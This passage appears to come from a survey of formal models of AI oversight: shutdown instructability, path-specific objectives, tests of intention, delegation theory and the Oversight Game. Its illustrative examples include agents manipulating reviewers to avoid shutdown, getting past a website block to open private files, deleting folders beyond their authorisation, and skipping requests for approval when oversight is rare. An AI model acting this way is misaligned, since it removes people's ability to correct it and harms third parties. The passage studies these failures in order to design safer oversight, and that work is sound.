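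This guarantee doesn't require the agent to tell the reviewer everything useful. Suppose one folder in 50 is still in use, and the reviewer could identify it from the owner's name. If every report includes the name, she stops the harmful deletion and the average value is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. If the reports leave it out, she can only judge the average, which is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. Because this is above zero, she can let every deletion go ahead and still count as vigilant. Both policies are shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that such an agent could also manipulate people in other ways if it did enough good to compensate, for example by curing cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

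They compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not she asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks, so she gets the right result but has no control. If she came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would be worth −1 to her, while shutting the chatbot down would be worth 0.

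A policy is "non-obstructive" if it would still serve the human at least as well as shutdown after her values and behaviour changed. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves her vigilance if and only if the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance.

The model covers the human withdrawing permission but not granting it. If the human says nothing, the agent may carry on, even if nobody authorised it to start.

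### Which algorithms satisfy the conditions

Carey and Everitt compare four methods.

| Method | What it achieves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A weaker form of instructability, covering only requests that actually occur | Indifference keeps the human vigilant; the agent can still obey after its first action; shutdown is never harmful on average |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | Indifference keeps the human vigilant and the agent cautious; an obedient policy exists |
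| Assistance games | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the human's values, knows what she has seen and controls shutdown; she never requests it needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets the three conditions; the designer can calculate them |

Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016. The agent scores each plan by adding the plan's normal utility if nobody requests shutdown to its shutdown utility if somebody does. Both utilities count in full, however likely a request is, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely.

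This solves the problem of the loose wire that the compensated agent neglected. Suppose that finishing the task adds 10 to the agent's score, repairing the shutdown button subtracts 0.1, and failing to shut down on request subtracts 1,000. Ignoring the wire scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, while repairing it scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so the agent repairs it.

Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the human well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating an operator increases the agent's ordinary reward and sometimes also keeps her from requesting a shutdown she would prefer. The agent manipulates her under both kinds of indifference, and her average utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given her 0.

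Assistance games fail in a different way. In another example, the human wants one of three options, and manipulation makes her name the next one on the list. An agent that knows this can manipulate her and still work out which option she wants. If it is wrong about how she reacts, her average utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone and following her request would give her 2/3 whether or not the agent is right about her reaction.

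Constrained optimisation, the paper's own proposal, maximises an ordinary reward while requiring the agent to satisfy all three conditions. It works by definition, but vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or favouring actions with small or reversible effects, but expect that some of these will not always ensure vigilance.

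### Path-specific objectives

Causal indifference makes the agent ignore its influence along one path, from its first action to the human's request. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the same idea to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to deliberately influence in harmful ways. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the device that calculates the agent's reward.

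A path-specific objective scores an action a as

U(a, with Z as the default action would have left it)

where Z is the delicate variable. The action can still earn reward in other ways, but not by changing Z.

In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 and the short route is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to take the short route. A path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

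For the storage agent, Z is the reviewer's approval and the default action is the full report. Both reports now score 4, because the calculation uses a 40% approval rate for each. But if the vague report gains 0.1 for taking less effort, it scores 4.1 and the agent sends it. The reviewer still approves the vague report 90% of the time. The agent has no incentive to mislead her, but it misleads her as a side effect of saving effort.

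Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are stable, which they say is hard to prove. They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

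Besides establishing stability, a designer needs the right diagram, a decision about which variables are delicate, a default action, and an estimate of how the delicate variables would behave under that action. For a single request, the company could show the full report to a sample of reviewers and count the approvals. Over several steps, experiments alone can't measure a path-specific effect, so she would need a simulation or further assumptions.

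### What an agent intends

Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate variable. They take this idea of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Intention in this sense concerns what the agent was trying to bring about, not what its principal wanted.

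On their definition, an agent intends to affect a variable by an action if some alternative would be at least as good as that action once the variable is fixed at the value the action would give it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because he will inherit if Rufus dies. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were going to die anyway. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

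Suppose instead that Louis wants both of them dead and that either death alone would be reason enough to use the bomb. Fixing only one death no longer changes his choice. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of variables that, when fixed together, would remove his reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths.

Whether a result counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the evaluator considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

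Intending to affect a variable differs from intending its resulting value. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a second definition for intending a particular outcome, which requires the outcome to be the best that the action could lead to. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that this definition can count outcomes as intended even when the agent had no power over them. If a video recommender does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, the definition implies that the recommender intends this, even though it cannot put anyone to sleep.

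Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause outcome o by action a if some alternative a′ would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause o too:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

As before, o can be part of a larger set of outcomes, but only if every member of the set is needed. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent meant to cause the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an agent to intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that outcome to utility. This is the same test as for a control incentive.

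### A test for an intended breach

Suppose an agent is looking for a spending figure on a government website, and the site blocks the agent. The agent gets a utility of 10 for finding the figure, −1 for bypassing the block, and 2 for stopping to report that the figure is unavailable. In both of the following cases, the agent bypasses the block and opens private files. In the first, the figure is in those files. In the second, the figure is in a public file in the same directory, and the agent copies the whole directory to get it.

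| | Figure in the private files | Figure in a public file |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the block | 9 | 9 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 |
| Stop, but with the private files already open | 10 | 2 |
| Was opening the private files intended? | Yes | No |

In the first case, an agent that already had the private files would do better to stop, so it opened them as a means of getting the figure. In the second, already having the files wouldn't help the agent, so opening them was a side effect.

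An evaluator could run this test by giving the agent the contents of the private files at the start and checking whether it still goes round the block. Ward and colleagues prove that such behavioural tests agree with their definition if the agent always chooses the best policy for its situation and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They apply the idea to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. An agent trained only with the coin at the far end kept running to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so reaching the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

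Language models are harder to test this way, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome can also affect the model in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Read literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. These demonstrations used single prompts, so they don't show how often the test misleads.

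The website test could go wrong in the same way. Handing over files marked "private" might remind the agent that it shouldn't open them, and it would stop because of that reminder. The evaluator should therefore also run a version that mentions the private files without supplying their contents. If the agent also stops in this version, the reminder may explain the change.

Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent was almost certain to cause. Under their definition, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not intend to kill the passengers. An evaluator who excused every side effect would therefore excuse too much. In both website cases the agent opened files without authorisation. The test is mainly useful for choosing a fix. The second agent may only need a tool that copies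 one file at a time, but the first would still have a reason to open the private files. Intention also does not determine whether an action is authorised, since penetration testers intend to break in and have permission to do so.

### Who draws the diagram

All of these methods depend on a correct diagram. If the storage company assumes that its reviewer always inspects the folder herself, it will leave out the arrow from Report to Approval. The diagram then shows no control incentive on her approval, but the agent still has one if she relies on the report.

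Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller must know the causal relationships, but reply that many of these follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. That is a good answer for the arrow from Approval to Score, because the company wrote the scoring rule, but a weaker one for how a tired reviewer reacts to a vague report. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams. For example, the agent might discover midway through a task that a second person could approve its requests.

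A modeller who only wants to rule out control incentives can safely draw every arrow she is unsure about. An extra arrow can suggest an incentive that doesn't exist, but it cannot remove a path. However, a diagram with arrows almost everywhere rules out very little. Adding uncertain arrows is not a safe approach for path-specific objectives or tests of intention, because these also depend on how much each variable affects the others.

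Judging intention requires a diagram of what the agent believes, which may differ from the facts. Ward and colleagues use a standard philosophical example in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are the same person in a diagram of the facts, so only a diagram of the driver's beliefs, where they are two people, shows that he did not intend this death. Similarly, if an agent mistook a government website for a mock-up, the diagram of its beliefs would not include the real government agency. The evaluator usually has to infer that diagram from the behaviour she is trying to explain.

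Experiments can check some arrows. The storage company could vary the wording of reports at random and see whether the approval rate changes. That would show whether the agent can influence the reviewer, but not whether she has the right to approve deleting another team's folder.

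## Choosing which decisions to delegate: beliefs, values and reach

In the storage example, somebody put the agent in charge of freeing space before anyone knew about the old folder. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls this a second-order decision. A walker at a fork in a trail makes a first-order decision when she picks a path, and a second-order decision when she decides how to pick, for example by following a rule or taking advice. People often make the second-order decision well before reaching the fork, to save effort later.

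Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model this as a choice for the principal. She can make decisions herself or hand them to an agent with its own beliefs and its own utility function, and she is unsure what these are. An assistance game starts with an agent that already has the human's goal. Here the principal has to judge whether an agent that may not share her goal is good enough for the work. Her answer depends on three things:

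- accuracy, or how good the agent's beliefs are;
- value alignment, or how closely its objectives match hers;
- reach, or which decision problems the agent can get to and what it can do there.

A decision problem is a set of options, each of which has a payoff in every possible state of the world.

### Delegating every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values and faces the same problems, so that only their beliefs differ. She can delegate everything if, in every decision problem, she expects at least as much from the agent's choice as from any option she could pick herself. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition called total trust:

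E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

E(X) is the agent's estimate of a quantity X, and E_π is the principal's expectation. For any X and any number t, if the principal learns that the agent's estimate of X is at least t, her own estimate of X must also be at least t.

Without total trust, there is always some decision she should keep for herself. Suppose X is the value of deleting a folder, and she thinks that the deletions the agent rates at 8 or more are worth 3 on average. If the alternative to deleting is a sure gain of just under 8, the agent will delete whenever its estimate is 8 or more. She expects an average of only 3 from those deletions, so she would do better to take the sure gain every time.

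With total trust, she has no reason to overrule the agent. If it picks option A over option B, its estimate of A − B is at least 0. Hers is then at least 0 as well, so she agrees with the choice. The proof for more than two options is longer.

The agent can meet this condition without being certain which state the world is in. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the state is either a or b, and the principal considers them equally likely. The agent is 80% sure of a when a is true and 90% sure of b when b is true. On a bet that pays 1 for naming the right state and −1 for naming the wrong one, the principal expects 0 from her own choice and 1 from the agent's.

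Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ from the principal's. They prove that she can delegate every problem only if the agent strictly prefers one act to another whenever she would do so after learning the agent's beliefs and values. They describe this condition as near-perfect alignment.

The proof constructs a decision problem from a single disagreement. Suppose that, if the agent has certain beliefs and values, it prefers act b and she prefers act a. In the constructed problem, the two options are a and b if the agent has those beliefs and values, and are identical otherwise. The agent's choice then matters only when she thinks it is wrong, so she does worse by delegating. The proof assumes that acts can be combined in this way, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either of two options it ranks equally.

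For example, suppose the storage agent counts the loss of a needed folder as −100, while its user counts it as −200. If neither can ask anyone, the agent deletes a folder when the probability p that someone needs it is below 1/11, or about 9%. The user's threshold is still just under 5%. She can't delegate the full set of decisions if it includes even one folder with p at 7%, because the agent would delete that folder, which has an expected value of −4.7 for her. But if every folder on the server has a p below 4% or above 10%, she and the agent would always make the same choice, so she can delegate all the decisions.

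The theorem is therefore a weak argument against ordinary delegation, which rarely covers every possible problem. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Restricting the problems also allows more disagreement between the principal and the delegate. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a forecaster who always gives a 60% or 40% chance of rain, and a principal who is certain it will rain when the forecast is 60% and certain it will stay dry when it is 40%. She thinks the forecaster is far too cautious, but she would still rather let the forecaster handle any bet on rain than bet without seeing the forecast.

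### The noisy expert

Most principals have to delegate before they know which problems will come up, so they can only ask whether the agent will do better on average than they would. In Herrmann and colleagues' first worked example, Alice can open a box worth −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average.

Bob has better information because he sees one of the two values not in the box. But he gets a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 if he opens the box, and Alice doesn't know which. The table shows what she gets in each of the 12 equally likely cases. The last column shows what she gets if Bob has no bonus or penalty and so shares her values.

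| In the box | Bob sees | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 | Bob with Alice's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 12 | 11 | 14 |

Delegating to Bob is worth (12 + 11)/12 = 23/12 to Alice, and deciding for herself is worth 24/12, so she should keep the decision. Delegating to a Bob who shared her values would be worth 14/6 = 28/12. His extra information therefore adds 4/12 to the value of delegating, and his different values reduce it by 5/12. Delegating would be better if his private interests were slightly weaker or his information slightly better.

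Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a score instead of the average payoff:

S = L − G

L is the expected loss from errors, which include opening a losing box and leaving a winning one closed. G is the expected gain from the winning boxes opened. A lower score is better. Alice's is 20/12 − 44/12 = −2. For Bob they print 21/12 − 32/12 = −11/12, but this sum omits a 3 and an 8 from their table of cases, where the gains add up to 43/12. The table also counts a gain of 5 each time Bob leaves a −5 box closed, although G covers only boxes that are opened. Without those gains, G is 33/12 and Bob's score is −1. The conference version, by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), repeats the 32/12. Alice's score is better than Bob's under any of these figures, so their errors do not affect the conclusion.

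### Reach

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two boxes that Alice can't. Each comes across one box at random from those within reach, knows its possible contents, and opens it if their average value is at least 0.

| Box | Possible contents | Choice | Loss | Gain | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Open | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
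| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Open | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | Leave | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 (Bob only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Open | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 (Bob only) | 5, 5, 5 | Open | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Alice's average loss over three boxes is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, so her score, loss minus gain, is −0.11. Bob's average loss over five boxes is 1.53 and his average gain is 3.10, so his score is −1.57. In plain payoffs, she averages 0.67 and he averages 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, even though he judges each box exactly as she does.

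More reach can also make an agent worth less. If Bob's two extra boxes were like box 3, he would average 0.40 and Alice should decide for herself. In this version of the model, anyone can turn down a box without penalty, so an agent with good judgment never averages less than 0. But a real agent may do damage just by gaining access to something, as when it opens a private file to see what is inside.

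Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice could benefit from delegating even if Bob were trying to hurt her, provided that the worst of his options was better for her than the best of her own. That condition can't hold with the boxes, because a hostile Bob could always leave a good one closed.

### Problems with the score

The score counts a missed gain twice, because leaving a winning box closed both raises L and lowers G. Opening a losing box only raises L, so the score favours agents that act too readily.

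Suppose each folder on the server has a 5% chance of being needed. The user leaves them all alone because deleting one is worth 10 − 210 × 0.05 = −0.5. Her score is 9.5, entirely from missed gains. An agent that deletes every folder has an L of 0.05 × 200 = 10 and a G of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, for a score of 0.5. Under the score, she should delegate the decision to the agent, even though she expects to lose 0.5 per folder by doing so.

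Herrmann and colleagues also give a simpler rule for cases where both parties face the same problems: compare L alone. Here the values of L are 9.5 and 10, and the rule gives the right answer. Counting avoided losses as gains, as their table of cases does, would also work here, but an agent facing different problems would then earn credit for every new danger it met and declined.

The double counting can matter in the reach example too. If Bob charged a flat fee of 1.3, his score would be −0.27, still better than Alice's −0.11. But she would average only 0.60 if she delegated, compared with 0.67 if she decided on her own.

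Another example is meant to show that delegation can pay even when Alice and Bob have different values, but it fails for a different reason. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice leaves it closed. Bob sees one of the amounts not in the box, is more cautious than Alice about some gambles, and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues give him a score of −700/12 against her −150/12 and conclude that she should delegate, but his score leaves out the fee. Across the 12 cases, the boxes Bob opens are worth a total of $275, or about $23 a case, so delegating would pay only if he charged less than that. At $50, Alice ends up about $27 worse off than if she did nothing.

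None of this affects the theorems, which use expected payoffs. A principal can also use them to assess a particular delegation, by comparing the payoff she expects from her own problems with the payoff she expects from the agent's.

### A grant as a choice of problems

In this model, a user authorises an agent by choosing in advance a set of decision problems to delegate to it. An evaluator can therefore judge the authorisation separately from the agent. If a user gave the agent access to her own team's folders with good reason to expect it to do well on them, the authorisation was reasonable even if the agent later lost a folder. If she gave it the whole server without considering what else was there, the fault may lie in the scope she chose.

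Reach is closer to access than to authorisation, because it covers whatever the agent can get to. Suppose a user authorises the agent to clear only her team's folders. On 19 nights out of 20 it does so, which is worth 8 to her. On the other night it deletes another team's files, which is worth −100 to her. Delegating is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6 a night, so she should delegate if the alternative is worth 0. The deletion enters this calculation only as a low payoff, just as losing one of her own team's files would. The agent in the model has beliefs and values but no duty to stay within what she authorised.

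The payoffs also reflect only what the principal cares about. If all the harm fell on the other team and she didn't care, delegating would look even better, although she had no right to let anyone delete that team's files. Models of delegated authority cover who can pass on a permission, and to whom.

In the main model, the principal chooses once whether to delegate and can't withdraw the delegation. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a repeated version, in which the principal chooses each time whether to decide herself or delegate, and learns from the results. In their preliminary simulations, she usually settled on the better option. She can stop delegating from the next round, but she can't interrupt a decision the agent has already started.

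They warn that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. If an agent destroys a needed folder once in every 15 deletions, its user loses an average of 4 per deletion. Yet the agent has an even chance of making its first ten deletions without destroying a needed folder.

Herrmann and colleagues' principal limits which decisions the agent makes, but a principal who is unsure of an agent can also restrict what it observes. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who chooses which facts about patients to show an AI before it predicts who needs treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. They find that the designer should reveal the attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and pool all other patients.

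### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied delegation inside companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. They list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority.

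Suppose a company requires a user to approve every deletion. She gets 200 requests a day, reads 20 and approves the rest unread. She has formal authority over all 200, but the agent has real authority over the 180 she doesn't read. Herrmann and colleagues' principal either decides or delegates, so their model doesn't represent someone who keeps the right to decide but seldom uses it. An evaluator who found 200 approvals in the log would know only that the user had formal authority.

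It can be reasonable to approve requests without reading them. Alice's own choice is worth only 1/12 more to her than Bob's, so if the time and attention she needs to decide are worth more to her than that, she is better off letting his choice stand. She has then in effect delegated the decision to Bob, but nobody has recorded the delegation or set its scope.

Alice could also keep the decision and ask Bob what he saw. If he answered truthfully, she would open the box unless he had seen the 8, and would average 28/12, more than she gets by delegating or by deciding without him. But if Bob gets a bonus for opening the box, he may not want to tell her that he saw the 8, because she would then leave it closed. Aghion and Tirole likewise show that how much people communicate depends on who has formal authority.

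Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority always stays at the top, because a boss can overturn anything a subordinate decides. This is true of an AI agent only while somebody can still reverse its actions. The storage agent's user can withdraw its permission the next morning but can't recover the folder.

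## Asking at each step: the Oversight Game

In Herrmann and colleagues' main model, the principal chooses only once whether to delegate. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the human and the agent choose again at every step.

"The Oversight Game" starts with an agent whose training is finished. Its fixed policy, σ, proposes an action in each state. A control layer around σ gives the agent and the human one choice each. The agent can "play", which means acting on its own, or "ask". At the same time, without seeing the agent's choice, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee".

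| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Human allows it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The human can correct the agent in only one of the four cases, when it asks and she oversees. If the agent plays, she can't stop it, however closely she is watching. OpenAI was able to do this in September, when it stopped a run after its monitoring raised an alert. If the agent asks and she trusts, the action goes ahead as though she had approved it, which is how the user in the previous section handled 180 of her 200 daily requests.

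Overman and Bayati make the choices simultaneous because people can't watch every decision as it happens, so in practice they decide beforehand whether to pay attention. The off-switch game is the single-step special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down. The agent in that game defers because it is unsure what the human wants, whereas in the Oversight Game it learns from rewards when to defer.

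### One step of the game

The human may not know what reward σ was trained on, or understand the task well. Overman and Bayati therefore give both players the same new reward, built from things she can specify:

R = −λ·[unsafe action carried out] − c_ask·[agent asks] − c_over·[human oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. λ is the penalty for a violation, and the two cost terms represent the human's effort in dealing with a question and in checking the action. Finishing the task earns nothing under this reward, so only saved effort can outweigh the penalty. In the first section, a valuable task could outweigh the penalty for unauthorised deletion.

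Let λ be 50 and each cost 0.1. The storage agent is about to delete a folder, there is a 1% chance that this is a violation, and the human's correction is always safe. The expected rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Agent asks | −0.6 | −0.2 |

If r is the chance of a violation, asking and overseeing together score −0.2, while playing and trusting together score −50r. Asking and overseeing therefore score higher when r exceeds 0.4%.

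But neither player can bring about joint oversight alone. If the human trusts, asking reduces the payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing else, so the agent does better to play. If the agent plays, overseeing reduces the payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing else, so the human does better to trust. Playing and trusting is therefore an equilibrium, even when both players would prefer joint oversight. The penalty doesn't affect either comparison, so this would remain an equilibrium even if λ were 50 million.

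A larger penalty does make neglect easier to escape. If the agent expects the human to oversee with probability y, and the chance of a violation is r, asking avoids an average loss of 50ry but lowers the payoff by 0.1. The agent therefore asks when r × y is above 0.2%. For the folder, y has to be above 20%. If the chance of a violation were 10%, y would only have to be above 2%. An agent whose user reads one request in ten won't ask about risks below 2%, although asking and overseeing together would be worthwhile from 0.4%. The human makes the same calculation using the probability that the agent asks.

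Overman and Bayati cite a proof that two players in a game like this, each gradually improving its own policy separately, will reach or come close to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. In the paper's experiments, both players began by intervening often, which made neglect a less likely outcome.

An agent can have the same reason not to ask even when it knows that an action is harmful. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way. Taking an item from that shelf will probably bring down the stack, an outcome worth −840 on average. The operator can't see the sensor data. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is dangerous and values a safe retrieval at 430. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead.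 Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her mind, so the robot takes the item without asking.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when a shelf is dangerous, being asked would give the operator a reason to stop the robot, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. As in Garber and colleagues' examples, the value of asking depends on what the human infers from being asked. Tong also partly analyses repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from what happens after each action and from the robot's earlier requests.

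### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

When the players share a reward, whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati prove a more general result that allows their rewards to differ, as long as the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game there is a single function, Φ, with the following property: if one player changes policy and the other does not, the change in the first player's value equals the change in Φ. Each player's value can then be split in two:

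V_agent = Φ + D_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + D_human(agent's policy)

Each D is a remainder that the player's own policy can't affect. The result also needs the "ask-burden" assumption that D_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state.

The local alignment theorem states that if such a switch leaves the agent no worse off, it leaves the human no worse off either. The proof takes a few lines:

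- D_agent depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed, so Φ has not fallen.
- D_human has not fallen, by the ask-burden assumption.
- V_human is the sum of Φ and D_human, so it has not fallen.

The argument can be repeated for a series of switches, provided the human's policy stays fixed throughout.

Most of the protection comes from the assumptions. In an example with separate rewards, where the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down, Overman and Bayati obtain the ask-burden assumption by assuming that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes the case where she most needs oversight. For example, suppose the agent values deleting a folder at 10, the human loses 200 if it is deleted, and she would stop half of the agent's requests. By playing instead of asking, the agent gains 5 on average, while the human loses 100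 on average, minus the small cost of being asked, which she avoids.

The ask-burden assumption can also fail for a human who wants to be asked because the decision is hers. Being asked benefits her whatever happens afterwards, and Overman and Bayati introduce the assumption to rule out such benefits. They consider this natural because they want to find out when people can safely reduce oversight, but it means the theorem does not protect her interest in giving or withholding permission.

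The Oversight Game also proves a weaker guarantee without the ask-burden assumption. If each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part no larger than κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent reduces the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.5, as in one of the paper's tests, and γ at 0.99, as in its first gridworld, the limit is 200, which equals the penalty for four violations at 50 each.

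### Safety with the least oversight

Overman and Bayati prove that if λ is large enough, the best joint policy under the shared reward never carries out an unsafe action. Among the policies that never do, it has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing.

The 2025 version of the theorem suggests that λ is large enough if it exceeds (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), which is 20 when each cost is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The one-step example shows that this is not enough when violations are uncertain. If λ is 50 and the chance of a violation is 0.3%, the expected penalty for neglect is 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 cost of joint oversight, so the best policy accepts the risk.

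The revised version treats safety as a hard requirement and separately gives a condition under which a finite penalty λ ensures it. Every unsafe policy must have a probability of at least η of causing a violation, and λ must exceed (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η). With λ at 50, this holds only if η is above 40%. The printed proof also counts every violation at the full λ, although the reward discounts later ones.

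Because the shared reward leaves out the original task, a safe policy might do that task badly. Overman and Bayati bound this loss by assuming that each correction lowers the expected task score by at most ε compared with letting σ continue. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99, as long as nobody shuts the agent down.

### The gridworld and the tool-use tasks

In the gridworld experiment, the frozen policy σ follows an efficient route across a map, to which Overman and Bayati add hazards that were absent in training. In the 2025 version, the human corrects the agent with a random safe move, which represents someone who can recognise danger but doesn't know the way. Violations were frequent at first but fell rapidly to zero as the two players learned to ask and oversee near hazards and mostly let σ run elsewhere. The agent still reached the goal, but the random corrections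 made its route longer.

In a variant, only the agent bore the penalty for asking and only the human bore the penalty for overseeing, which was ten times as large. Violations again fell to zero. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so at least a fifth of the agent's requests went unchecked.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a map of about ten states, with two risky decisions on average. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the agent and the human, and each learned separately. They trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30.

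In one scenario, a user hosting a party at 8 p.m. tells the agent to give smart-lock access to everyone she invited by email. The agent might misread the guest list, or it might grant permanent access because she gave no end time. If it acts without oversight, the chance of a violation is 80% at the first point and 75% at the second, and each violation carries a penalty of 40. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 from the payoff, and completing the task adds 30.

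Never intervening scores −32 on average, and intervening at every step scores about −18. Overman and Bayati give a score of about +21 for intervening only at the two risky points, but this appears to leave out half the cost of intervening and the 30% chance that the human halts the task at the first point. Calculated the same way as the score for constant intervention, it is about +10.5, which is still clearly the best of the three.

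The table shows how often each model intervened, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks, risky steps | About 85% | 99.2% |
| Human's model oversees, risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks, safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human's model oversees, safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

A violation can happen only if at least one of the models fails to intervene at a risky step. If their failures were independent, they would have left about 28% of risky steps uncovered at the start of training and 1% at the end. Since 70% to 95% of uncovered risky steps lead to a violation, the violation rate at risky steps would have fallen from between 19% and 26% to just under 1%. The trained models averaged +8.58 on the test scenarios. The models already covered most risky steps early in training, so much of what they learned was to stop intervening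 at safe ones.

The high starting rates also help to explain why the models avoided mutual neglect. The smallest expected penalty at a risky step was 0.7 × 18 = 12.6. Ignoring later steps, asking was therefore worthwhile for the agent if it expected oversight more than about 24% of the time. The prompts told both models to intervene when an action was risky, and they started far above that level. A pair that started with an inattentive overseer might have learned to neglect risky steps instead. The results cover only the ten runs that Overman and Bayati call "successful", so they don't show how often training fails.

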